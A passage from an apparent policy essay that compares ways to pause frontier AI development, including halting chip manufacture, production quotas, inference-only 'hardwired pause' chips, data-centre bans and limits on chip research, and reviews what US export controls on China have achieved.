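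The supply of materials is less concentrated. Shin-Etsu and SUMCO are the major suppliers of wafers, several Japanese firms make the light-sensitive coatings, and Linde, Air Liquide and Air Products sell the purified gases.

*AI Breakout Time*, a post on LessWrong, argues that strict oversight of ASML, which makes lithography machines, could control the whole chip supply chain at once, and that $400 million purchases are much easier to trace than $40,000 ones. But a ban on new machines wouldn't stop TSMC from printing chips for years with the ones it already has. According to the campaign group PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button*, ASML's machines have remote off-switches, mainly in case China invades Taiwan. Using them would also stop the production of phone and computer chips.

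A government that wants a quick and narrow effect would do better to restrict the packaging and memory used in AI chips, which phones mostly don't need in the same form. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, a book that argues for a worldwide halt, similarly says that AI chips and phone chips are made with some of the same equipment but differ enough for inspectors to check that a factory makes only phone chips.

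### Why a halt takes effect late

If every factory stopped making AI chips today, the 20 million or so frontier AI chips already in use would keep working. If the compute stock grew by a factor of 2.6 in the past year, about 62 percent of it is less than a year old, so few chips will wear out soon.

The largest training run uses a small part of the stock, and developers can raise that share. If the share is s₀ now and can rise to s₁, and training compute would otherwise grow by a factor g each year, the halt starts to restrict the largest run after

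t = ln(s₁ ÷ s₀) ÷ ln g

years. Take a run that uses 2 percent of the stock and could use 20 percent. Training can still grow tenfold, which at five times a year lasts 1.4 years. During that time the largest runs grow exactly as they would have without the halt.

Both shares are guesses. William Fithian, a Berkeley statistician who co-wrote the October proposal, told Nautilus that OpenAI probably trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. That is about 0.5 percent of the world's frontier chips, though probably a larger share of their computing power, because a new data centre has newer chips than average. For the upper share, Normal Computing's *AI inference needs new hardware* cites Deloitte's projection that inference will take two thirds of AI compute in 2026. The remaining third has to cover all companies' training and experiments, so a company that wanted 20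 percent of the stock for one run would have to rent chips from its competitors or withdraw them from paying customers.

| Largest run's share now | Delay if it can rise to 5% | Delay if it can rise to 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.4 years | 2.3 years |
| 2% | 0.6 years | 1.4 years |

Developers can also delay the effect by training for longer. Extending a run from 100 days to nine months gives 2.7 times as much training compute and adds another 0.6 years to the delay. If the government announces the halt six months ahead and factories keep up their recent pace, the stock of chips grows by a factor of 1.6 in the meantime, which adds 0.3 years.

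Chip lifetimes hardly affect when the halt begins to bind. If a tenth of all chips fail each year, the wait in the main example falls from 1.4 years to 1.3. Lifetimes matter more afterwards. If every chip works for exactly six years, most of the decline in computing power comes in the fifth and sixth years of the halt. Because most chips are new when the halt starts, 95 percent of the computing power remains after three years, 85 percent after four, 62 percent after five and none after six. Owners would probably keep chips running longer if they couldn't replace them.

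The earlier example, in which danger begins at 100 times today's effective compute and algorithms improve threefold a year, shows how long this delays the danger. In the last column, danger begins at 1,000 times today's effective compute. Both columns leave out retirements and use the rise from 2 to 20 percent.

| Restriction | Wait if danger begins at 100 times | Wait if it begins at 1,000 times |
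|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 years | 2.6 years |
| Chip manufacture halted | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| Training compute frozen | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |

Halting chip manufacture would delay reaching the danger level by about five months in the case where danger is nearer, compared with two and a half years for a training freeze. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the halt would cause no delay, because someone would reach the danger level before it began to constrain them. The halt works better if danger is further away, and the calculation leaves out the slower algorithmic progress that a chip shortage would probably cause.

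To get an immediate effect, a government has to stop developers from moving existing chips to training. It could do this by setting a ceiling on training runs or, as the AI Futures Project suggests, a minimum share of compute for outside customers. Halting chip manufacture would then support the training limit by keeping the number of chips inspectors must watch from growing.

### A full halt or a quota

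A full halt would end the manufacture and sale of all AI accelerators, the specialised chips used in AI data centres. Governments would enforce it through export controls on lithography machines and agreements with chip factories. This approach is attractive because an advanced factory costs many billions of dollars, takes years to build and is very hard to hide. A halt would also restrain developers who have not signed an agreement, including those who start from free models, because they all need chips.

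Restricting manufacture would have a large economic cost because scientists, weather forecasters, banks and medical imaging companies use the same chips. One advocate of a full halt expects it to cost trillions of dollars, but considers this acceptable partly because existing chips would keep doing their current work. Those chips could also keep training models, however, so a full halt without a limit on training would impose much of its cost before it had much effect on frontier AI.

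*Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* proposes getting rid of the existing advanced chips along with the factories. It argues that society would then not have to choose between government surveillance of everyone and terrorists armed with biological weapons. Getting rid of the existing chips would remove the delay, but also nearly all the benefits of existing AI.

A quota is milder than a complete halt. Barnett would let factories keep producing, with governments tracking the output closely so that only monitored data centres receive new chips. Koopmanschap and Barten would halt any factory that inspectors cannot track and keep a complete halt in reserve. A quota can also limit how many chips are made. If governments held output at last year's level, the compute stock would grow by about 62 percent in the first year, 38 percent in the second and 28 percent in the third. After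 three years it would be 2.8 times its present size, instead of almost 18 times at the recent rate. If chips last six years, keeping the stock at its present size would eventually require factories to replace a sixth of it each year, which is roughly a quarter of last year's output.

Such a quota has to be measured in computing power, because manufacturers would respond to a limit on the number of chips by making bigger ones. Cerebras, an American company, already turns an entire wafer into a single processor with 4 trillion transistors, 50 times as many as an H100.

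Quotas cost less than a halt and are easier to reverse, but they require officials to decide who gets the chips. The companies that already own the most chips would be best able to wait for new ones. A quota also does not solve the reallocation problem, since every chip it permits can still be used for training.

### The hardwired pause

The October proposal tries to separate the two uses of a chip. It comes from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions in the United States, Britain and Canada. Three of them, an economist, a statistician and a philosopher at Berkeley, summarised it for newspapers (Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*). They call it a hardwired pause because the chips themselves would prevent new frontier training.

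Under the plan, factories would first stop making chips that can train AI models and switch to inference-only chips, which omit or restrict certain operations that training needs. The philosopher Wesley Holliday told Nautilus that these chips could also block any model that had not passed safety standards. He expects them to prevent recursive self-improvement through new training, because neither people nor models could use them to train a successor. Copies of an approved model could still propose better algorithms, but they would have few chips for testing them.

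Inference-only chips would take time to produce, so governments would have to control existing AI chips in the meantime. Owners would register their chips, and inspectors would either verify that the chips were not training models or configure them to make training hard. Fithian expects registration to catch the vast majority of chips, because businesses that buy $10 million of computer equipment report it to the tax authorities to claim a large deduction. As inference-only chips arrived, governments would phase out the old ones so that nobody could use them to restart the race.

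That phase-out could in principle be quick. At last year's rate, factories would need about 20 months to produce as much computing power as now exists. But those 20 months would begin only once designers had suitable chips ready, and demand for inference would keep growing in the meantime.

Eichengreen and his co-authors suggest that some training could continue if states cooperate enough for international bodies to run "scientific preserves", where researchers would use training-capable chips for declared and transparent work. These preserves would help researchers who need to train models to study safety, but each would also keep some of the equipment that the rest of the plan tries to remove.

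The economic argument for a hardwired pause is that people could keep using existing models while work on new ones stopped. A hospital or a software firm could buy more inference every year, whereas a full halt would leave them sharing a fixed and ageing supply of chips. The pause would also make cheap, specialised chips more attractive. A manufacturer can build one model's weights (the numbers adjusted during training) into the circuit. Customers hesitate to buy such a chip today because a better model appears within months, and a pause would remove that objection.

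### How long it could last

The researchers conclude that the pause could last ten years or more. They acknowledge that this depends on how fast training becomes more efficient. It also depends on the United States and China both wanting a pause if each can confirm that the other is keeping to it. Holliday said that an American pause alone might last a while and encourage China to join, but the paper does not study that case.

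Fithian supports the claim by pointing to how large a violation inspectors would have to catch. He says a cheat would need a fleet of chips like the one that trained Astra, at a site larger than Central Park, while pretending to use it for something else. He adds that all of China has less computing hardware than OpenAI. Eichengreen and his co-authors expect that a cheat would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years to go significantly beyond today's frontier.

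These figures are reasonable for the largest models, but they overstate what someone breaking the rules would need to build a very good one. If Astra's chips are about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 and run at 40 percent of their peak speed, 100,000 of them would perform roughly 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in five months. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which about 8,000 of the same chips could perform in that time.

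Algorithmic progress then reduces the number every year. Suppose again that a dangerous model needs 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP with present methods, or about 48 million H100s for a month. The table shows how far that number falls during a pause.

| Yearly algorithmic progress | H100s needed for a month after 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 4.6 million | 440,000 |
| 2 times | 1.5 million | 47,000 |
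| 3 times | 200,000 | 820 |
| 10 times | 480 | Less than one |

A cheat who took a year instead of a month would need a twelfth as many chips. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. A ten-year pause therefore looks achievable if algorithmic progress is 1.6 times a year, doubtful at 2 times, and out of reach at 3 times unless governments also find almost every old chip. The pause might slow algorithmic progress, making the lower rows of the table less likely than they are today, but ten years still looks like the optimistic end of the range.

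The researchers give several caveats of their own:

- Policymakers in Washington and Beijing may lack the patience to keep cooperating.
- Countries might abandon the pause if nobody takes a sufficiently complete census of existing chips.
- Governments would have to monitor chip factories strictly.
- The developers of approved models could become privileged monopolists unless regulators stop them from exploiting their position.

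Fithian also said the verification tools would need some time to become reliable. Holliday thought political willingness might be the hardest part, although he expected that to change quickly if AI-enabled attacks crippled important infrastructure.

### Can a chip run models without being able to train them?

A model answers a question by passing numbers forward through its layers and multiplying them by its weights. Training begins with the same forward pass. The chips then work backwards through the layers to calculate how each weight should change, then update the weights. The forward pass takes about two operations per weight for each token, and the backward pass takes about four.

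Training a large model also requires much more communication between chips than running one. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains that every chip must share its results with the others before the next step can begin, so tens of thousands of chips must work as one system. A designer can therefore make a chip impractical for training by giving it slow connections to other chips, leaving out the memory and operations that the backward pass uses, or making the weights impossible to change.

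Chipmakers already build chips that specialise in inference. Google's eighth-generation TPU comes in two versions, the TPU 8t for large-scale training and the TPU 8i for inference. But a chip specialised for inference may still be able to train models, because the backward pass consists mostly of the same kind of multiplication as the forward pass. *First-Order LoRA Training with Phone NPUs* (2026) describes using a phone's neural processor, which manufacturers include for inference, to handle the frozen parts of a model while the ordinary processor trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how the model behaves. Training an adapter on a phone is very far from training a frontier model, but it shows that software can use hardware intended for inference to help with training.

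Reinforcement learning creates a larger gap, because the model's practice attempts are inference. Suppose that a developer generates 12 tokens for each one it learns from. Generation takes 24 operations per weight and learning takes six, so inference makes up 80 percent of the work. If inference-only chips did that part, a given number of training-capable chips could support a reinforcement-learning run five times as large. (The ratio of 12 is only an example, and it varies a great deal between tasks.)

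Whether inference-only chips can help in this way depends on how strictly they restrict which models they can run, because after each update the developer needs new attempts from the updated model.

| Kind of chip | What it can run | Use in reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| General inference chip | Any model that fits | Can generate attempts from every updated version |
| Chip that accepts only approved models | Approved weights | None for new versions, unless someone breaks the lock |
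| Chip with one model built in | That model, perhaps with a small adapter | Can generate data from the approved model or help train an adapter |

A rule that defined inference-only chips by their inference speed would therefore miss much of today's most productive training. The pause requires chips of the last two kinds. Even with these, a developer could generate text from an approved model and use it to train another model elsewhere, but that kind of distillation mostly reproduces existing abilities.

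A chip with one model built in already exists. Taalas, a Toronto start-up, revealed the HC1 in February 2026. It contains Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, and produces about 17,000 tokens a second. That is roughly 48 times the speed of Nvidia's processors on the same model, according to Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026). AMD agreed in August to buy Taalas. In *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025), Chinese researchers, some of them at the chip company Cambricon, proposed a similar design to save energy.

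The article *Hardwired* explains that the HC1 draws about 200 watts and needs no high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. Training-capable chips depend on both, so if the permitted chips need neither, governments could restrict the two supplies tightly without stopping the growth of inference. General inference chips such as the TPU 8i do need high-bandwidth memory, so a plan that allowed them would lose this advantage.

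Size is the main obstacle. The HC1 is a large chip but holds only 8 billion weights. At the same density, a model with a trillion weights would take 125 chips, which would have to pass results to one another. Changing the model is a smaller obstacle. According to *AI baked into silicon*, Taalas has to alter only two of the chip's roughly 100 layers, which takes about two months. A regulator could therefore replace a model that turned out to be unsafe, but only by replacing every chip that contained it. The HC1 also accepts adapters, so the rule would have to specify which ones are legal.

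### Who gains from a freeze, and who rebuilds the chain

A hardwired pause would make regulators' approval of a model extremely valuable to its owner. If factories could build only three models into chips, the three owners would face no new competitors for a decade. Monopoly is therefore a more serious problem for this design than for a training limit, under which a newcomer could still buy chips and offer a better service with a smaller model. Governments could cap licence fees or approve open-weight models, whose developers let others use them. But nobody could withdraw an open-weight model if it proved dangerous on the old chips.

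Chipmaking would probably become more concentrated too. Nvidia has taken over the technology of Groq, one of the leading inference start-ups, under a licence that US senators and the Federal Trade Commission are examining. *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026) finds that customers who want the type of fast inference chip Groq developed must now get it from a large cloud company or an established chipmaker. But SambaNova, an independent maker of inference chips, recently raised $1 billion at a valuation of $11 billion. A ban on training-capable chips would remove Nvidia's strongest product and might help such firms gain market share. A full halt or a quota would not help them, and would make the chips companies already own more valuable.

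States that lose access to AI chips may try to make their own. Fithian considers it possible for the United States or China to build the whole chip supply chain domestically, but very hard to do so in secret if both countries' intelligence services are looking for it. Koopmanschap and Barten agree that no covert factory can make frontier AI chips today. They suggest tracking the manufacturing equipment as well, in case smaller amounts of computing power become dangerous later.

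An open attempt is more plausible. China is the furthest along, having tried to build its own supply chain under export controls. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) cites an estimate that relaxing US rules would let Chinese buyers purchase nearly a million of Nvidia's H200 chips, more than twice as many comparable chips as China's own factories would make this year. That puts domestic output below 500,000. A country outside the pause with an industry of that size could still train a large model within a few years, so the halt would only slow it. If China joined, inspectors would have to monitor its factories too, and ten years is long enough for other countries to reconsider.

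### Banning new data centres

A ban on data-centre construction also limits how much hardware developers can install. A town council can pass such a ban without an agreement with Taiwan or the Netherlands. The AI Now Institute, which advises communities on local data-centre rules, recommends that local governments require a special permit for each data centre, with conditions that last as long as the site does. The council can revoke the permit if the owner breaks those conditions. Senator Sanders has called for a federal moratorium, citing job losses and experts' fears that AI could escape human control.

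A ban on data center construction is a cruder way to slow frontier AI than a limit on chips. It blocks sites for ordinary cloud storage as well as for training, yet companies can still install faster chips in existing buildings. Factories keep producing chips, so those that can't go to one town go to another, or to a country where American inspectors have no access. A national moratorium would send fewer chips to other towns but more to other countries. Local bans also don't affect chips already in use, so companies could still reallocate them, just as they could under a halt in manufacture.

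Researchers at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, regard broad bans as a risk in themselves. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want governments to prepare now for AI that automates its own research, partly because a public backlash could otherwise lead to poorly reasoned measures like these. In the full report, the institute recommends that Congress make sure companies can build data centres in America. Instead of broad bans, its researchers would prefer to slow particular kinds of research if necessary and speed up the use of existing AI.

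Local opponents of data centres often worry about utility bills, water use and air pollution, which limits how much their bans reduce the risk from AI. A developer can address those concerns by paying for its own power plant, recycling its cooling water and meeting air-quality rules, and still install as many chips as before.

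## Restricting research on better chips, and what export controls have shown

Limits on factories and data centres restrict how many chips developers can install, but each new generation of chips does more computing for the same money and power. A government that wants to hold AI back for a long time might therefore also restrict the research behind those improvements. No government has tried this worldwide. The closest test is the four-year-old US campaign to keep advanced chips and chipmaking tools out of China.

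### What makes a chip better

Engineers improve AI chips by shrinking the transistors, putting more silicon into each package, speeding up the memory, designing circuits for particular tasks and using less precise arithmetic. Smaller transistors are the best-known source of progress. The number of transistors that fit in a given area has doubled about every 2.5 years for half a century, according to *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress*, an essay on the Alignment Forum. Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* explains that the trend has stalled by some other measures.

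AI chips have lately gained more from other changes. Manufacturers can't print a single piece of silicon, or die, much larger than about 850 square millimetres, so designers now place several side by side. Nvidia's Blackwell chips join two. Designers have also turned to arithmetic on shorter numbers. The Ascend 950, from Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, performs 1 quadrillion operations a second on eight-bit numbers and 2 quadrillion on four-bit ones.

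Figures in Epoch AI's comparison of Huawei and Nvidia allow a rough breakdown. Nvidia's H100 performs about 2 quadrillion eight-bit operations a second, and its B300, a recent Blackwell chip, performs 13.5 quadrillion four-bit ones, which is 6.75 times as many. If the shorter numbers and the second die each account for a factor of 2, what remains for smaller transistors and everything else is

6.75 ÷ (2 × 2) ≈ 1.7

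Operations per second also leave out memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes an index that includes them. By that index, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

The next few years look similar. Nvidia's Feynman chips, expected in 2028, will reportedly stack two layers of logic to fit more than 500 million transistors above each square millimetre, compared with 224 million in its Rubin chips. One layer would hold about 250 million, so finer printing raises density by only about 12 percent, and stacking accounts for the rest of the increase. A rule against research on smaller transistors would miss most of these gains, and a rule broad enough to catch them all would have to cover memory, packaging and even number formats, which are closer to mathematics than to manufacturing.

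### Why a freeze takes effect late

The chips that will go on sale in the next two or three years are already in development. TSMC plans to bring one new manufacturing process into production by 2028 and another by 2029. Basic research takes much longer to get from the laboratory to the factory, about 15 years according to a secondhand estimate in the Alignment Forum essay.

Suppose performance per dollar keeps growing by a factor of 1.49 a year, and a freeze lets companies finish three years' worth of chips already in development.

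| Years after the freeze begins | Performance per dollar without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.2 times today's | 2.2 times |
| 3 | 3.3 times | 3.3 times |
| 5 | 7.3 times | 3.3 times |
| 10 | 54 times | 3.3 times |

In the earlier example, where a dangerous model is 1.7 years away with no restriction, this freeze would not delay the model, while an immediate halt to hardware progress would delay it by three and a half months.

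The long-run effect is large, and it matters most for detecting cheats. By the end of a ten-year pause with twofold algorithmic progress, the dangerous model in the previous section's example would need about 47,000 H100s for a month. An equally powerful cluster would then cost about as much as 14,000 H100s cost today with the freeze, or about as much as 870 without it. Better chips also use less power for the same work. Nvidia advertises 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt for Rubin as for Blackwell, so a job that needs 10 megawatts of Blackwell chips would need less than 2 megawatts of Rubin chips, well below the size that satellites reliably find.

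### Could governments stop the research?

The essayist Gwern argued in *Slowing Moore's Law*, written largely in 2012, that restricting chip research could slow progress in computing. If all research ended, manufacturers could still make existing processes somewhat cheaper, but prices would soon level off. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, because the fixed costs are enormous. A new factory cost about $1.5 billion in 1998 and $5 billion in 2010, and TSMC was planning one for $26 billion. Twenty companies could make 130-nanometre chips, but only five could make 22-nanometre chips a decade or so later.

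Gwern argues that regulation would slow progress even if it drove chip production into smaller, scattered factories. Manufacturers cut costs by producing in volume and learning from it, so moving to small factories to escape regulation would make chips more expensive and thereby slow progress.

Gwern's main evidence that progress is fragile comes from hard drives. In October 2011, floods in Thailand hit a region that made a quarter of the world's supply. Storage prices had been halving about every year. Gwern had paid $51 for a 1.5-terabyte drive that March and expected the same capacity to cost about $25 a year later, but it cost $100, which put prices two years behind the trend. They never caught up. By August 2014 a dollar bought 33 gigabytes, well below even Gwern's lowered forecast of 79.

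The floods are weaker evidence about restricting research than they appear, because they damaged factories but left the engineers' knowledge intact. Prices might also have fallen more slowly even without the floods, since the industry was merging into three companies and buyers were moving from desktop computers to tablets. The case does suggest that a concentrated industry can take years to recover from a shock.

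Gwern did not recommend a freeze and thought China would probably refuse to join one. The essay is mainly about delaying the emulation of human brains on computers, and in it Gwern warns that slower economic growth also causes deaths. Anthony Berglas, whom the essay cites, had proposed a ban on making faster processors to keep AI from getting the computing power it needs. He later stopped believing that governments could restrict hardware effectively.

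The same advances in transistors and packaging also improve phones, medical scanners and weapons. In a 2003 paper that Gwern quotes, Senator Joseph Lieberman rejected a Pentagon-run chip factory because the military relies on commercial firms for new advances. Defence ministries would therefore want exemptions from any freeze, and secret military programmes are the hardest to inspect. Engineers also increasingly use AI to lay out and check circuits, so a ban would have to restrict how people use existing models.

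For a pause of two or three years, restricting chip research would bring almost no benefit to justify these harms. For a pause of ten years or more, supporters can argue that without the restriction, secret clusters would become cheaper and better chips would be ready when the pause ended. But if governments already control which AI chips factories make, most new designs will not be manufactured. A cap on the performance of finished AI chips would therefore achieve much of what a research ban would, without affecting phones and scanners. Inspectors can also test a chip far more easily than they can assess a line of research. The United States already uses such caps in its export rules.

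### The US controls, from October 2022 to late 2026

The United States began tightening controls on chip exports to China in 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. In October 2022, the Commerce Department took the decisive step of restricting sales of both advanced AI chips and the tools to make them. Japan and the Netherlands, the other two countries that produce advanced chipmaking tools, soon adopted similar rules, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI*.

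The first rules restricted chips partly based on how fast they could exchange data with other chips, so a manufacturer could comply by slowing the connections. According to Mondaq, the government switched in October 2023 to performance density, roughly computing power per area of silicon. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it aimed to restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make those critical for military advantage. In December 2024, it added high-bandwidth memory to the controls. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* gives the purpose of that round as delaying China's advanced AI and impairing its domestic chip industry.

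US policy then changed several times. In April 2025, the Trump administration required a licence for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to satisfy the earlier rules, but it relented in July. In December 2025, Trump said he would allow sales of the much stronger H200 if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026). Officials began reviewing applications case by case in January, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). Myre's *Business opportunity or security threat?* (2026) reported that by May they had approved nearly 900,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies, including two that the Pentagon links to China's military.

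Few if any of these chips arrived. Washington required them to stay in China, while Beijing told companies to use Nvidia chips only abroad, according to the newsletter AI Central. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) found that the chips were still not shipping in September. In November Nvidia said it had halted the sales, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the policy allowing them would not change (International Business Times, *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*).

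Meanwhile, officials tried to stop Chinese companies from getting access to chips through other countries. Guidance in May 2026 confirmed that the licence requirement also covers Chinese-owned firms outside China, as Quartz (2026) reported. The rule of 16 November also covers chips that Chinese companies use remotely. It applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second times the number of bits in each number. An H100 scores about 2,000 × 8 = 16,000, so the threshold is about 750 H100s, the figure in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), or about 330 of Nvidia's newer chips. Doubling a chip's speed by halving the number of bits doesn't change its score.

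The rule can apply to chips already installed in a foreign data centre if their use changes, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). It also extends the licence requirement for advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The requirement already covered roughly 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

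### What happened to China's hardware

China has far less computing power than the United States. Of the AI compute sold since 2022, 72 percent has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including Chinese-made chips, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Not counting smuggled chips, Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world total at the end of 2025, and their share had been falling (Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*).

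Huawei's output gives a more direct view of what the controls on tools and memory have done.

| Epoch AI's figures for 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Output in H100 equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Four-bit operations per second, current chip | 2 quadrillion | 13.5 quadrillion |
| Memory bandwidth, current chip | 4 terabytes a second | 8 terabytes a second |
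| Transistors per square millimetre, newest process | 113 million | 224 million |

Huawei's newest chip has about half the arithmetic performance of the four-year-old H100. The gap is smaller for inference than for training, because inference often depends on memory bandwidth. If the Ascend 950 costs about $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it provides as much bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300.

SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, can't buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, so it uses older ones and prints each layer in several passes, which is slower and riskier. Epoch AI expects this to limit SMIC to the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process until at least 2030. AI Central reports that SMIC is already running a pilot line at that level and plans to double its 7-nanometre capacity this year.

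For now, memory is the tighter constraint. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the December 2024 controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects them to run out this year. Memory made in China would support only 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips. Another 750,000 use a slower kind of memory, and the rest depend on stockpiles and smuggling. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output would be around 1 percent of Nvidia's in 2028. Under very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, its output might reach 12 to 18 percent of Nvidia's 2028 level by 2030.

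These are estimates of what factories can make, and Epoch AI's margins of error are wide. But even at the extremes of those margins, Huawei's share for this year is at most 6 percent.

### How much China smuggled

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate equals about 3 percent of the world's AI compute and a third of China's. At the top of the range, smuggling would have supplied most of China's AI chips.

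The researchers estimated the trade in two ways. On the export side, they listed alleged diversions from indictments and news investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100 equivalents. Half of that total came from the Super Micro case, in which prosecutors allege the diversion of $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. On the import side, they multiplied the number of dealers in China, where selling these chips is legal, by the amount each sold. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000.

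Nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. The listed cases imply a total of about 350,000 chips if investigators find 80 percent of it, and 2.8 million if they find 10 percent. Neither figure is discounted for false allegations or for chips that never reached China. The researchers based their central guess of 25 percent on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

Other evidence also suggests that the flow is large. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The listings implied a total stock of about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS considered the data patchy. C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit networks, identified three likely routes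 into China, including direct purchases by universities and research institutes.

None of these estimates includes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. That was generally legal before the November rule.

### The gap between the models

The hardware gap is wide and growing, but the gap in measured capability has shrunk. In early 2023 the best US models led the best Chinese ones by between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points, depending on the test. The lead is now 2.7 points, according to figures from Stanford's 2026 AI Index that the website *US vs China* reproduces. Scores bunch together as models approach a test's maximum score, so part of the narrowing may come from the tests themselves. The comparison also leaves out models that American companies have not released.

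A small lag is what one would expect if catching up is easy. Suppose that a country has a seventh as much compute for its largest run, roughly the ratio of the two national shares above, and that the compute needed to match an existing model falls 16-fold a year, the median estimate for catching up given earlier. The follower then matches the leader after

ln 7 ÷ ln 16 ≈ 0.7 years

or a little over eight months. At threefold progress, it would take 1.8 years. Large differences in hardware can therefore produce fairly small differences in the best model each country has, especially when the follower can distil the leader's models.

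A shortage of chips may affect AI companies' sales more than their models' test scores. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Lower prices and weaker demand could explain some of that difference, but a company without enough chips can't serve many customers, however good its model is.

### Did the controls slow China or spur it on?

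Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei can't catch Nvidia and that the controls should stay. The best support for this view is that Huawei is weakest in finely printed logic and fast memory, which the controls target. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run on Huawei's chips, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia's. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that the switch to Huawei chips delayed DeepSeek's next model.

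The opposing view is that scarcity pushed China to learn to do without American chips. After the United States cut Huawei off, the company developed its own technology, and in 2023 it released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made in China (Brookings' *Ball game's over*). When he ran Nvidia, Jensen Huang made a similar argument to Trump, saying that sales would keep China dependent on American chips and slow its own chip industry. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, told Myre that selling China the chips was like selling the Soviet Union rockets during the moon race.

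China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, and Gwern's essay described heavy subsidies for it a decade earlier. The Institute for Progress argues that Beijing would create demand for domestic chips whatever Washington sold, and events in 2026 support this. The United States offered the H200, which is stronger than any chip Huawei makes, and Beijing steered its companies away from it. The Institute for Security and Technology had warned that China could approve imports selectively or tie them to purchases of Chinese chips. The controls may have made Beijing more determined, since a supplier that has cut off a customer once can do so again, but they also denied China the tools it needed most.

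The claim about efficiency is stronger than the one about self-sufficiency. SemiAnalysis describes how Chinese companies learned to process more requests at once and to split the stages of inference between different machines. Epoch AI thinks Chinese developers could help Huawei as American developers helped Nvidia, by pushing its chips to their limits and reporting the faults. But that process has barely begun, and they still choose Nvidia when they can. On balance, the controls seem to have slowed China's hardware by years and its best models by much less.

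### From one country to all of them

In one respect, a worldwide freeze on hardware research could be more effective than export controls have been. China got around some of the controls by obtaining technology from an industry that kept improving elsewhere. Huawei's best chip of 2025 contained logic made by TSMC and memory made in South Korea, and perhaps a third of China's computing power was smuggled. Under a worldwide freeze, there would be no better chips to smuggle because nobody would be making them.

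Countries would be less willing to enforce a general freeze on chip research than the export controls suggest. The controls still let Nvidia and TSMC sell their best products to everyone else, while a general freeze would require them to stop developing those products. Even the narrower controls have been hard to sustain. The US government tightened, relaxed and retightened them within two years, partly at the urging of Nvidia's chief executive. China can also retaliate. It has threatened countermeasures against the November rule, and its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire that month, according to The Straits Times.

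The controls also keep China from tools and methods that others already have, which is an easier task than stopping TSMC's own engineers from finding new ones. Huawei's plans suggest how engineers would respond to a partial freeze. The company aims to quadruple the performance of its chips between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, although its manufacturing process will fit only about 20 percent more transistors into the same area. The remaining factor of

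4 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 3.3

has to come mostly from larger dies and from putting more of them in each package. Huawei may miss this target, since bigger packages fail more often. It also plans to start stacking logic in 2030, two years after Nvidia. A freeze that covered transistors but not packaging would push every chip designer in the same direction.

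## Restricting research on better algorithms

Every limit on chips or training runs weakens as researchers learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations. A government could try to slow that research. The easier way is to limit the chips available for experiments, which should reduce how much researchers discover. A government could also act directly by banning some research, restricting its publication, or limiting the use of AI systems as researchers.

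### Would a shortage of chips slow the research?

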